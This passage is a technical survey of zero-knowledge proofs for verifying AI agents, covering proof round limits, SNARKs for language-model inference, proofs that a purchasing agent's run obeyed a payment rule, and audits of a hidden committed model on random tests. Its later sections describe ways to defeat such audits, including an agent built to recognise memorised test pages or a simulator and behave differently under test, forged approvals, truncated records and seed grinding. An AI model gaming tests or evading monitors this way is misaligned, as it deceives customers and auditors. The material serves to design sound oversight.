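A verifier can solve problems in BPP without a prover, so such protocols exist only for problems that don't require one. Both theorems hold for arguments as well as proofs. The condition on the cheating probability is necessary because three-message protocols exist for all of NP if the prover can cheat successfully with probability 1/2.

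The proof for three messages and public coins considers a malicious verifier that computes its reply by applying a hash function to the prover's first message. Rewinding such a verifier is useless, because a new first message leads to a new, random-looking reply. If a simulator nevertheless succeeds, one can turn it into a test for whether $x$ is true:

1. Run the simulator on $x$ and answer each of its first messages with a fresh random string, repeating the same answer if it repeats a message.
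2. Accept if the simulator outputs a conversation that would convince the honest verifier.

The simulator often succeeds when $x$ is true, because it cannot distinguish these answers from the hashing verifier's, but it almost always fails when $x$ is false. If it did not, a cheating prover could run the simulator, forward one of its first messages to the real verifier and give the simulator the real reply as the answer. If the simulator makes at most $t$ attempts, the cheating prover picks the right attempt with probability at least $1/t$, which would contradict soundness. The test is therefore an efficient randomised algorithm for the problem.

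This theorem is a limit that applies to hidden models, although Nayebi cites it as a "compiler". Suppose the commitment is perfectly binding. If a BPP algorithm could decide whether $c$ opens to an agent that passes the check, it could distinguish commitments to passing agents from commitments to failing ones, so the commitment would not be hiding. The developer's claim is therefore outside BPP if the commitment is secure, and the theorem rules out a constant-round public-coin proof of it with a black-box simulator.

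### Five messages: the verifier commits first

The limit does not rule out constant-round protocols in which the verifier keeps a secret. Goldreich and Kahan make the verifier choose its lines and commit to them before it sees any commitments from the prover. For a graph with $n$ points and $|E|$ lines, they run $t = 2n|E|$ copies in parallel.

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | prover | the choice of a claw-free pair for the verifier's commitment |
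| V0 | verifier | an absolutely hiding commitment to $t$ random lines |
| P1 | prover | absolutely binding commitments to $t$ freshly shuffled colourings |
| V1 | verifier | the opening of its $t$ lines |
| P2 | prover | the colours at the two ends of each line, if V1 was a valid opening |

The two kinds of commitment cannot be swapped, because a prover with unlimited computing power could then cheat. If V0 hid the lines only computationally, the prover could read them and colour just those lines correctly. It could also choose the colours after seeing the lines if P1 were only computationally binding. With the commitments as shown, the probability of successful cheating is below $e^{-n}$.

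The simulator can now learn the lines instead of guessing them. It commits to arbitrary colours at P1 and waits for the verifier to open its lines at V1. Then it rewinds to just after V0 and commits to colours that are correct on those lines. The verifier has to open the same lines again, because opening different ones would require finding a claw.

A remaining difficulty is that a malicious verifier may sometimes refuse to open its lines. Let $a$ be the probability that it opens them when the simulator has committed to arbitrary colours, and $b$ the probability when the colours fit. Because the commitments are hiding, $a$ and $b$ differ by a negligible amount, but their ratio can still be very large, as with $a = 2^{-n}$ and $b = 2^{-2n}$. A simulator that rewinds until it succeeds reaches the second stage with probability $a$, and that stage takes $1/b$ attempts on average, so the overall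 average is $a/b$, which is $2^n$ in this example.

Goldreich and Kahan's simulator avoids this by first estimating $a$. After one successful opening, it repeats the first stage until about $n^2$ more openings succeed, and then limits the second stage to about $n^2/a$ attempts. Since it reaches these repetitions only with probability $a$, the factor $1/a$ cancels and the expected running time is polynomial.

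The protocol needs claw-free functions, which exist if factoring certain large numbers or computing discrete logarithms is hard. Assuming that claw-free functions exist is stronger than assuming that one-way functions exist, which need only be easy to compute and hard to reverse. According to Katz's *Which Languages Have 4-Round Zero-Knowledge Proofs?*, collision-resistant hash functions are also enough. Such a function compresses long inputs to short outputs, and nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output.

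The verifier fixes its lines in advance, so an extractor cannot simply ask the prover about different ones, and proving knowledge takes extra work. Lindell (2012) proved that constant-round zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge exist for all of NP, which researchers had believed without a written proof.

### Four messages, and what Katz ruled out

An argument can use one message fewer than a proof because it only has to resist provers with limited computing power. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge in Two Rounds* (Feige and Shamir, 1989) gives a four-message argument for all of NP, counting a message and its reply as one round. Katz reports that this argument relies on one-way permutations, and that Bellare and colleagues later built a four-message argument from any one-way function. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that no black-box zero-knowledge protocol for all of NP can use fewer than four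 messages unless NP is contained in BPP.

An NP-complete problem almost certainly has no four-message zero-knowledge proof, again assuming black-box simulation and negligible cheating probability. Katz showed that a problem can have a four-message proof of this kind only if its complement is in MA, the class of problems where one message from a prover convinces a randomised verifier. If an NP-complete problem had such a proof, every agent that complies on every run would have a short certificate that a randomised checker could verify quickly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Five messages are therefore very likely the minimum for proofs.

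The argument extends Goldreich and Krawczyk's. In a four-message protocol, the verifier sends the first message, which may restrict what it can send later. Katz's malicious verifier receives many sets of random choices that all lead to the same first message, and it uses a hash of the prover's reply to choose which set to continue with. Finding such sets may be infeasible, so Katz has the all-powerful prover of the MA protocol supply them.

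For the developer, the difference between proofs and arguments matters less than these results suggest. A short commitment to the weights is binding only if the developer's computing power is limited. A developer with unlimited power could open it to a different model, even if the protocol were a perfect proof. Using a four-message argument of knowledge therefore doesn't reduce security against such a developer, because the short commitment already provides none. The difference would matter more if the commitment were long enough to bind even a developer with unlimited power.

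### Barak's way around the limit

A simulator may also read the verifier's program instead of treating it as a black box. Boaz Barak used such a simulator to build a constant-round public-coin zero-knowledge argument for all of NP, which Goldreich and Krawczyk had ruled out for black-box simulators. Barak assumed that collision-resistant hash functions exist.

The construction relies on a weaker form of secrecy. In *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, Feige and Shamir define a protocol as witness indistinguishable if the verifier cannot tell which of several possible witnesses the prover is using. Unlike zero knowledge, this property still holds when several copies of the protocol run at once. On its own, it may give the developer no secrecy, because if only one set of weights and randomness fits the claim, a protocol that published them would still be witness indistinguishable.

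Barak's protocol creates a second possible witness:

1. The verifier sends a hash function.
2. The prover sends a commitment to a meaningless string.
3. The verifier sends a long random string $\rho$.
4. The prover shows, with a witness-indistinguishable argument, that either the original claim is true or the commitment in step 2 contains the hash of a program that outputs $\rho$.

A real prover commits before it sees $\rho$, so it almost certainly hasn't committed to such a program and can pass only if the original claim is true. The simulator, however, has the verifier's program, which computes $\rho$ from the earlier messages. It commits to that program in step 2 and uses it as the witness in step 4, without rewinding.

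The following table sets out the limits and the protocols that reach them.

| Result | Messages | Scope | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldreich and Krawczyk, limit | three, or any constant number with public coins | black-box proofs and arguments exist only for BPP | none |
| Katz, limit | four | black-box proofs exist only if the complement is in MA | none |
| Feige and Shamir | four | arguments for all of NP | one-way permutations |
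| Goldreich and Kahan | five | proofs for all of NP | claw-free functions |
| Barak | constant, public coins | arguments for all of NP, simulator reads the verifier's program | collision-resistant hash functions |

Some cryptographic assumption is unavoidable. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) proves that constant-round public-coin zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP yield one-way functions, provided that small circuits cannot solve all NP problems. This holds even for protocols with large error rates, unless the errors are so large that the protocol becomes trivial. A trivial protocol, such as one that chooses at random between rejecting everything, accepting everything and revealing the witness, needs no cryptography.

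### Removing the interaction

Even five messages require the developer to be online whenever a customer wants to check the agent. The Fiat–Shamir transform turns a public-coin protocol into a single message. Since the honest verifier only contributes random choices, the prover can compute them with a hash function. For the parallel colouring protocol, it works as follows:

1. The prover prepares all its sets of commitments.
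2. It hashes the claim together with these commitments and reads the output as a list of lines.
3. It opens the colours at the ends of those lines and publishes everything as a proof.

Anyone can recompute the hash and check the openings. The prover cannot choose convenient lines, because any change to the commitments changes the hash. For the purchasing agent, the hash must cover the commitment to the weights, the payment rule and the horizon, because omitting part of the claim can allow forgeries.

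The transform requires more repetitions. In the interactive protocol, a cheater with a one in a million chance of success will almost certainly fail. With the transform, the cheater works alone and can keep preparing new commitments until the hash picks favourable lines, and a laptop could make a million attempts within minutes. Lowering the chance to $2^{-128}$ makes such a search infeasible, but takes 487 repetitions on the six-line graph instead of 76.

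Goldreich and Kahan's protocol is unsuitable for the transform because its verifier must keep the lines secret until V1, and a public hash function cannot hide them. Feige and Shamir's argument is more flexible, and Yung and Zhao applied the transform to it to get a two-message protocol for some problems.

Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal random function that everyone can query but nobody can predict. The simulator chooses the oracle's answers, so it can pick the list of lines first, prepare commitments to match, and then set the hash of those commitments to that list. Real hash functions have fixed outputs, so the proof is evidence that an actual system is secure, but not a guarantee.

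*Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* covers another way to remove interaction, in which both parties use a public string that neither of them chose, called the common reference string. Goldreich and Kahan stress that using such a string amounts to trusting a third party to generate it.

### Short proofs of long computations

A proof from the colouring protocol is longer than the computation it describes, and the verifier has to read the whole proof. A succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or SNARK, is far shorter. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* gives its typical size as constant or polylogarithmic in the size of the witness, and says that verifying it is much faster than repeating the computation. Succinctness does not guarantee zero knowledge, so SNARKs that are also zero knowledge are called zk-SNARKs.

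One family of SNARKs works in four steps:

1. The prover writes out every intermediate value of the computation and encodes the list redundantly, so that a single wrong step spoils a large share of the entries.
2. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains. This value, the root of a hash tree, commits the prover to the entire list.
3. The Fiat–Shamir hash of the root selects a few entries at random.
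4. The prover reveals those entries, along with the neighbouring hashes that connect each one to the root.

With $2^{40}$ entries, about a trillion, each revealed entry needs 40 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,280 bytes, so a proof that reveals 100 entries needs about 128 kilobytes of hashes. To make the proof zero knowledge, the prover mixes random values into the encoding so that the revealed entries carry no information about the weights.

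Other SNARKs replace the hash tree with a commitment to a polynomial. Berrang and colleagues use such a SNARK for systems described state by state. Their proof consists of two elements of an algebraic group, however many states the system has. These commitments need a reference string, and whoever generates it could forge proofs if they kept the secret randomness used to generate it.

SNARKs are arguments rather than proofs because they are so short. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same root and switch between them. But SNARKs are arguments of knowledge, which a short commitment to the weights requires.

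### When interaction still helps

A non-interactive proof convinces everyone who sees it, which suits a regulator that has to justify an approval in court or share it with other countries. A developer who wants to reassure one customer during a confidential negotiation, however, may prefer a proof that the customer cannot pass on.

An interactive zero-knowledge proof is deniable. The customer could have used the simulator to produce a recording of the conversation, so the recording proves nothing to anyone else. The three-message parallel protocol does not offer this protection. A customer can compute its challenges by hashing the developer's commitments, as the malicious verifier does in Goldreich and Krawczyk's proof, and the recording then becomes a Fiat–Shamir proof that others can check. Goldreich and Kahan's protocol prevents this by making the customer commit to its challenges before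 it sees the developer's commitments.

Interaction also avoids relying on a random oracle, and the developer can use fewer repetitions because every failed attempt at cheating is visible. But a developer who answers many customers at once faces a further problem. Goldreich and Krawczyk constructed two protocols that are zero knowledge separately but leak a secret when they run side by side:

- In one, the prover names a set of strings and reveals the secret to anyone who can produce a member. Members are so hard to find that nobody succeeds.
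- In the other, the verifier names a set and the prover sends a random member, which looks like any random string.

A verifier that runs both protocols at the same time names the same set in the second and returns the prover's answer in the first. The example is artificial and assumes a prover with unlimited power, but it shows that a protocol that is zero-knowledge for one customer may not be for several at once. Running the protocols one after another is safe under the stronger definitions now in use, which allow the verifier to use information from earlier conversations.

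### The prover's computation costs more than the messages

If each message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, communication takes half a second in a five-message protocol and about 15 seconds in the sequential colouring protocol, which has 153 messages. The number of messages has little effect on the total time, but it matters for theory, for deniability and for customers who cannot stay online.

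The prover's work grows with the size of the computation. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a model with 10 billion weights and writes 200 tokens at each of its 50 steps. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so the run takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations. A prover that handled ten million operations a second would need about 230 days for this run. Methods designed for matrix multiplication avoid handling each operation separately, but the work still grows with the model's size.

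Berrang and colleagues' measurements show that a proof can require little communication but a lot of computation. Their proofs take one message, and for systems described state by state, the proof is the same tiny size for every system. But the prover's work in that scheme grows with the square of the number of states, and within two hours it could handle only about 4,000 states. A second scheme, for systems written as simple linear rules, reached about two million states in the same time. Nayebi's promise of a constant number of rounds therefore leaves open whether producing the proof would be practical for a developer.

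## Proving that one recorded run complied

To prove that a run complied, a developer has to cover the model's computation, the origin of every observation and the monitor's verdict. The model's computation is by far the largest part, and in 2026 researchers made it practical to prove for some models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. None of the systems described below covers all three parts for a model of that size.

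### From a run to a claim

Suppose a customer disputes the $36 charge for printer paper. The verifier knows the payment rule, the horizon, the order number and two commitments, one to the agent and one to the run. The developer keeps the agent and the run secret and proves four things about them:

1. The weights, prompts and list of tools open the commitment to the agent.
2. At every step, the agent's action is what these weights produce: $a_t = A_w(o_0, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1};\ \rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ stands for the random choices at step $t$.
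3. Every observation comes with evidence of where it came from, such as a digital signature.
4. The monitor reads this same run, which contains the disputed order, and finds no violation.

The verifier learns only that all four hold. If the order number were left out, the developer could answer the complaint with a proof about another customer's run.

The commitment has to include the list of tools because an agent can gain abilities without any change to its code. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, raises this objection to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a design that commits to the agent's program but not to tools the program discovers later.

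The developer must not control the random choices either. If it did, it could rerun the agent with new choices until the agent happened to ask for approval. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives these choices from a random number that the client supplies.

The monitor is the cheapest part to prove. Let $y_t$ be 1 if $a_t$ is a payment and 0 otherwise, and let $z_t$ be 1 if $o_t$ is an approval and 0 otherwise. Let $g_t$ record whether an approval has arrived by step $t$, starting from $g_0 = z_0$. The crude payment rule then becomes two equations per step:

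$$g_t = g_{t-1} + z_t - g_{t-1} z_t, \qquad y_t\,(1 - g_{t-1}) = 0.$$

In the complying run, the agent pays at step 4, when $g_3 = 1$, and the second equation holds. In the violating run, it pays at step 3, when $g_2 = 0$, so the left side equals 1. The equation fails, so the developer has no true statement to prove. A fifty-step run needs only a few hundred equations. Recognising payments and approvals in the recorded text takes more equations, because the proof must also cover the program that extracts tool calls from the model's output.

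*AgentProof*, a small proof of concept, covers only the monitor. It proves that a log of actions complied with a policy and reveals a single bit. According to its documentation, it does not prove the model's identity. It also hides the policy, which would not suit a regulator, since a hidden policy might permit everything.

### Turning a neural network into equations

A SNARK works with polynomial equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, so a neural network's fractions, rounding and non-polynomial functions must be translated into that form. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how two existing compilers, ezkl and zkml, do this.

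The compiler first multiplies every number by a power of two and keeps the whole part. With a factor of 16, 1.25 becomes 20 and 2.1875 becomes 35.

**Matrix products** make up most of the work in a language model. They consist of additions and multiplications, so they translate directly into equations, but writing one for each multiplication would be wasteful. To check a claim that $C = AB$, a verifier can instead pick a random vector $r$ and compare $Cr$ with $A(Br)$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. The sumcheck protocol, which Sable uses, extends this idea so that the verifier needs only one value from an encoding of each matrix, and the prover shows that this value matches the commitment. Sable's prime $p$ is about 2.1 billion, which would leave too high a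 chance of successful cheating, so Sable draws its random challenges from a larger number system with about $2^{124}$ elements.

**Rounding** is harder. The product of 20 and 35 is 700, but it now carries a factor of $16 \times 16$, and the next layer expects a factor of 16. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no division that rounds. The prover therefore supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$, and the proof checks

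$$700 = 16q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 16.$$

Only $q = 43$ and $r = 12$ satisfy the conditions. The result, 43, represents $43/16 \approx 2.69$, close to the exact product of 2.73. If a programmer left out the condition on $r$, the prover could choose any $q$ and set $r = 700 - 16q$. It could then change the network's intermediate values and "prove" that the agent asked for approval when it did not.

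**Nonlinear functions**, such as those that turn scores into probabilities, use lookup tables. The compiler computes the output for every allowed input in advance, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table. The prover shows that $r$ is in range the same way, using a table of the numbers 0 to 15.

Sable checks lookups in bulk with a method called LogUp. Let $a_i$ be the values looked up, $t_j$ the table's entries and $m_j$ the number of times the prover used entry $j$. LogUp tests whether

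$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X - t_j}.$$

Modulo $p$, however, $p$ copies of the same term add up to zero, so a prover could look up a false value $p$ times without affecting the sum. Running a sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights takes about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times more than $p$. Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches smaller than $p$. Ordinary sums can also exceed $p$ and wrap around, so every equation in Sable comes with bounds that rule this out.

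Removing unnecessary checks makes proving faster, but it is risky because removing one check can make another necessary. Suppose a circuit requires $x + y = 10$ and also requires both numbers to lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other one and the equation, so one can be removed. If both are removed, the circuit accepts $x = 1{,}000$ and $y = -990$. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a check only if the remaining ones still imply it. On average, it cut the number of constraints by 25.5% and proving time by 33.4%.

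Translating the model into whole-number arithmetic changes the agent. Language models normally run on floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server handles together. A proof needs a function with one exact answer, so the developer has to serve the whole-number version to customers. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on Wikipedia text and found that they had the same top-ranked next token at 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But a single different token can change everything the model writes afterwards, so a proof about a run of the whole-number version doesn't prove anything about a run of the original.

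### zkAgent: proving a whole transcript at once

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first SNARK system for complete agent runs. Earlier systems proved only the network's main computation for a single inference, so a provider could still cheat when turning text into the network's input or picking a token from its output scores. zkAgent proves these steps as well.

It handles a tool's reply in one of two ways, depending on where the tool runs:

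- If the reply comes from an outside website, a zkTLS proof shows that this text arrived over an encrypted connection from that site. TLS is the standard protocol for encrypting web traffic.
- If the provider runs the tool itself, a zkVM proof shows that a particular program produced the reply. A zkVM is a virtual machine that can prove what it computed.

zkAgent combines these smaller proofs with the proof about the model, so the verifier checks a single proof for the whole run.

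Its main reduction in proving work comes from covering the whole transcript in one pass. A language model generates one token at a time, and a rule called the causal mask lets each position use only the tokens before it. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change the results at earlier positions, so one pass over the finished transcript reproduces every prediction the model made while generating it. The proof covers this pass and checks that each token the agent wrote follows from the prediction just before it. Tokens from a tool don't need this check because the zkTLS or zkVM proof covers them.

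For a 512-token transcript, the single pass processes 512 positions. A prover that restarted from the beginning for every token would process $1 + 2 + \dots + 512 = 131{,}328$ positions.

The method fails if rounding depends on the whole input. A large number late in the transcript could then change the scale for everything before it, and the single pass would no longer match what the model computed at the time. Wang and colleagues set the scales from the weights alone, in a way that lets an honest prover complete a proof for every input.

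On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to prove a 512-token transcript, or about 205 seconds in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. In comparison, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving single inferences, took 767 times as long for proving and 4,361 seconds for verification. On a recorded run of a real coding assistant, zkAgent took 99.74 seconds for proving and 0.28 seconds for verification.

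*Binding Agent ID* produces one proof per turn instead. Each new proof also verifies the previous one, so the last proof covers the entire run. This lets an agent prove its work as it goes, but according to Zhou, each proof takes about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. Proving the purchasing agent's 50 steps would take about 100 minutes.

zkAgent's results show that one proof can cover a model and its tools together. GPT-2 is far too weak to shop for anyone, though, so they leave open what the same proof would cost for a useful agent.

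### The largest models with a full inference proof

In 2024, the system zkLLM could prove an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in just under 15 minutes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls this a milestone that was still far too slow for interactive agents. In March 2026, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* dismissed such proofs for personal agents partly on grounds of speed, citing a description of zkLLM as "thousands of times slower than plain inference".

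That objection is now much weaker. Proving a run with Solberg's Sable, released in November 2026, takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. On one graphics processor, Sable proved a run of all of Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

The largest model with a full inference proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve, the Anthropic system that Solberg describes, produced the proof. It handles stretches of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor, or roughly nine seconds of processor time per stretch.

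| System | Model and length | Proving time | Main limitation for agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | under 15 minutes | no tool replies |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | about 205 seconds | very small model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds, in batches | does not check random choices |

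Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. For now, Sable suits open models, or auditors whom the developer already trusts with the weights. Each proof for 4,096 tokens also takes up about 135 megabytes.

FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge and about 19 megabytes each. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than whether it was the top choice. If a purchasing agent's model ranked "pay" and "request approval" almost equally, the looser standard might accept either one.

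The earlier estimate for proving the purchasing agent's run with a general-purpose prover was about 230 days. The agent writes 10,000 tokens over 50 steps. If it reads at most another 6,000, the run is within the 16,384 tokens that Sable proved in 398 seconds. At the same price per second, the proof would cost about 28 cents. Sable's proof covered one continuous sequence, so a developer would have to add something like zkAgent's treatment of tool replies, as well as the monitor and zero knowledge. Several minutes is too long to wait before each purchase but acceptable for settling a dispute the next day.

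Verifiers who accept weaker guarantees can use much faster checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along one path through the network. This method relies on a statistical assumption about how these values differ between models, and it discloses the weights on the opened path.

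### Cheaper proofs about a single action

A developer can prove that an action satisfies a policy without proving the model's computation. Such a proof does not show which model chose the action, or whether a model chose it at all.

The gateway that Gopalakrishna (2026) built for *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* checks amounts without revealing them. Suppose an order must not exceed $40, and the agent wants to keep the order's $36 price private. The agent commits to the price, $v = 3{,}600$ cents, by computing $C = vG + rH$, where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a group and $r$ is random. The verifier computes $4{,}000\,G - C$, which is a commitment to $4{,}000 - v$, without learning $v$. The agent then proves that both $v$ and $4{,}000 - v$ lie between 0 and $2^{32} - 1$. If the price were $45, the second number would be $-500$, which in the group's arithmetic is equivalent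 to a positive number far above $2^{32} - 1$, so the proof would fail.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a general method for compiling written policies into equations. Zero stands for "true" and any positive number for "false". The statement $s = t$ becomes $(s - t)^2$, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Take the rule that a payment of $v$ to payee $k$ must match an approval for $v'$ and $k'$:

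$$(v - v')^2 + (k - k')^2 = 0.$$

A charge of $38 against an approval for $36 gives 4 instead of 0. With two approvals, the policy multiplies their two expressions, so matching either one is enough. The translation relies on squares never being negative, but "negative" has no meaning modulo a prime. Modulo 5, for example, $1^2 + 2^2 = 0$, so a wrong amount and a wrong payee could cancel out. An implementation therefore needs a proof system for ordinary integers or a different encoding.

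The Aegis protocol, from Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), is meant to let agents prove that they follow security policies. In its example, an agent may log data only if its clearance is at least as high as the data's classification. The clearance and classification are both public, and none of the constraints involve the agent's private state, so the verifier could check this example without any proof. The reported median proving time of 2.79 seconds comes from a simulation rather than a measurement. Adapala and Alugubelly drew the times from a distribution they had calibrated to have about that median.

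Zhou's scheme compares an agent's recorded output with the output of a replay. It proves that enough characters match without revealing either text, and only one chosen auditor can verify the proof. Zhou states that the proof does not show that the declared model produced the replay. The auditor has to trust whoever ran the replay, because two copies of one invented text would also match.

Even an honest replay can be weak evidence about a particular action. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly with randomness set to zero. On average, repeated outputs matched in 98.7% of characters for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5, while outputs of different models matched in 11.4%. The threshold that best separated same-model pairs from different-model pairs was 14.6%, and two outputs that match in only 14.6% of characters could easily differ on whether to pay.

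In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) tie a proof to one agent and one plan, so that nobody can reuse it for another agent or plan.

| Proof | Exact statement | Proving and checking time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna's gateway | the committed value lies between 0 and the cap | 6.2 ms and 1.0 ms | built and measured |
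| Gabbay's certificates | private data exist that make the compiled policy equal zero for this action | none measured | proposal |
| Aegis | clearance and classification lie between 1 and 4, and clearance is at least as high | 2.79 s, assumed | simulated |
| Zhou's replay scheme | the prover has two texts that match above a threshold | 174–750 ms and 1.3 ms | built and measured |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | the prover knows the agent's secret, and the plan with this hash satisfies the policy | 352 ms and 309 ms | prototype, measured |

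Gopalakrishna's figures are for a single range proof, but a cap needs two, so the actual time is probably up to twice as long. That would be around 12 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to require a proof for every payment.

This allows a different solution to the payment problem. The customer's device could sign each approval, with the payee, the amount and a serial number. The payment service would then refuse any charge without a proof that a matching signed approval exists, and it would keep a list of used serial numbers so that no approval worked twice. The stricter payment rule would hold for every charge through that service, whatever the model did. This approach works only for rules that someone can write as conditions on individual actions. A rule against misleading the customer, for example, cannot be written that way.

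### True proofs about false inputs

A proof about a committed value is valid even if the value is wrong. An agent about to pay $45 can commit to $36 and prove, correctly, that $36 is under the cap. Gopalakrishna treats this lack of source integrity, more than proving overhead, as the main limitation of cryptographic policies for agents.

Proofs of whole runs have the same gap. Suppose the developer inserts an invented approval at step 3 of the printer-paper run, and the model reads it and pays at step 4. The inference proof is valid because the model did respond to that text by paying, and the monitor finds an approval before the payment.

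The remedy is for whoever supplies an observation to authenticate it. A signature from the customer's device would prevent the developer from inventing approvals, provided the developer does not hold the key. For shop pages, zkTLS shows which server sent the text but not that the text is true, so a dishonest shop can still send a false total.

If the observation comes from another agent, its origin may be impossible to verify. Zhou shows that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines everything after it. For example, if the purchasing agent relies on a price-comparison agent that nobody can check, a proof would show that the purchasing agent responded correctly to the prices it received, but the other agent could have made them up.

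For values inside a company's own database, Gopalakrishna proposes running the prover in an enclave, a part of a processor that isolates a program and can attest which program is running. The attestation includes a hash of the committed value and the request, and the proof incorporates a hash of the attestation, so an attacker cannot combine a genuine attestation with a proof about something else. Gopalakrishna tested this only with a stand-in for the hardware, and anyone could compute the stand-in's secret key. The test showed that the parts work together but did not measure security against a real attacker. The enclave would also need its own encrypted connection to the database, because otherwise the computer hosting it could give it false values.

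The record can also be incomplete. An inference proof prevents the developer from deleting an action in the middle of a run, because the later steps would no longer follow, but the developer could still cut off the end. If the record of the violating run ended after step 2, before the payment, it would show no violation. FlashProve would accept a truncated reply as a complete one, whereas Sable proves that the reply ended according to the model's stopping rule. For an agent, the proof must also show that the run reached step 50 or that the agent had finished.

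Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that proving a request was authorised does not show that the system then carried out that same request. The software could prove that a $36 payment is allowed and then send one for $45. A signed receipt from the payment service, included in the run as an observation, would reveal the difference, but it would not reveal a payment made through another service that does not appear in the run.

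### What one compliant run implies about the next

The proof fixes the weights, prompts, observations and random choices. If all of these were repeated, the agent would take the same actions. If anything on a shop's page changes, for example if a countdown timer appears, the proof no longer applies.

If the developer chose the run, its compliance is no evidence of how often the agent complies. If the verifier picked the run at random and it complied, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation probability is at most 95%.

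If the developer proves later runs against the same commitment to the agent, the verifier knows that all the runs came from the same weights, prompts and tools, and can count them as evidence about one agent.

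## Proving that a hidden model passed a random test

Proofs about many runs of one committed agent are evidence about its violation probability only if the developer could not choose the runs. A verifier who has only the commitment can ensure this by supplying the test's randomness after the developer commits.

### Commit first, then draw the test

The verifier and the developer first agree on the payment rule, the horizon of 50 steps, the number of runs $N$ and a simulator $E$, the program that stands in for the environment. Then they proceed as follows:

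1. The developer publishes a commitment $c$ to the weights, prompts and list of tools.
2. The verifier sends a random seed $s$.
3. Both expand the seed into $N$ test cases with a public pseudorandom generator $G$. Each case fixes the simulator's random choices and the agent's own random choices for one run.
4. The developer runs the agent on every case and applies the monitor.
5. The developer sends one proof that the committed agent produced these runs and that the monitor found no violation.

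If $\mathrm{Mon}$ is 1 for a violating run and 0 for a complying one, the developer proves that it knows $w$ and $r$ with

$$\mathrm{Com}(w; r) = c \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Mon}_{\varphi,H}\big(\mathrm{Run}(w, E, G(s,i))\big) = 0.$$

The simulator also has to run inside the proof, because its replies depend on what the agent does. If the verifier simulated the shops itself, the proof wouldn't need to include the simulator, but the verifier would see every action the agent took.

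*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general template for such audits. It proves that a passing model also has the tested property on new data from the same distribution, up to a small error. The proof requires the test data to be independent of both the model and its training data.

### If the developer knows the test in advance

If the developer sees the 30,000 test pages before committing to a model, it can build an agent that stores a fingerprint of each page, asks for approval on those pages and pays immediately on all others. At 16 bytes each, the fingerprints take up less than half a megabyte. The commitment and the proof would both be valid, but the agent would be useless to a customer.

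A developer can cheat more subtly by forging the training data. Luck and colleagues forged data so that a model trained honestly on them passed the audit, so even a proof of honest training would not have exposed the cheating. One such model had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

Reusing a test has the same effect, because the developer learns the cases during the first audit. Every update to the weights therefore needs a new commitment, seed and set of runs.

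A fresh seed doesn't protect against an agent that recognises the simulator. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) compares this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently under test conditions. The verifier can make recognition harder by holding back some page designs until the developer has committed. The verifier should commit to those designs first, so the developer knows they were not tailored to its agent.

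### Who chooses the seed, and how often

A developer who picked the test pages directly could leave out the ones with countdown timers. Picking only the random seed would help the developer almost as much. An agent that pays without approval in one run out of 5,000 has a 0.25% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a violation, so the developer would find a seed that passes after about 400 attempts. If the developer stopped each attempt at the first violation, the search would take about two million ordinary runs in total, and only the seed that passed would need a proof.

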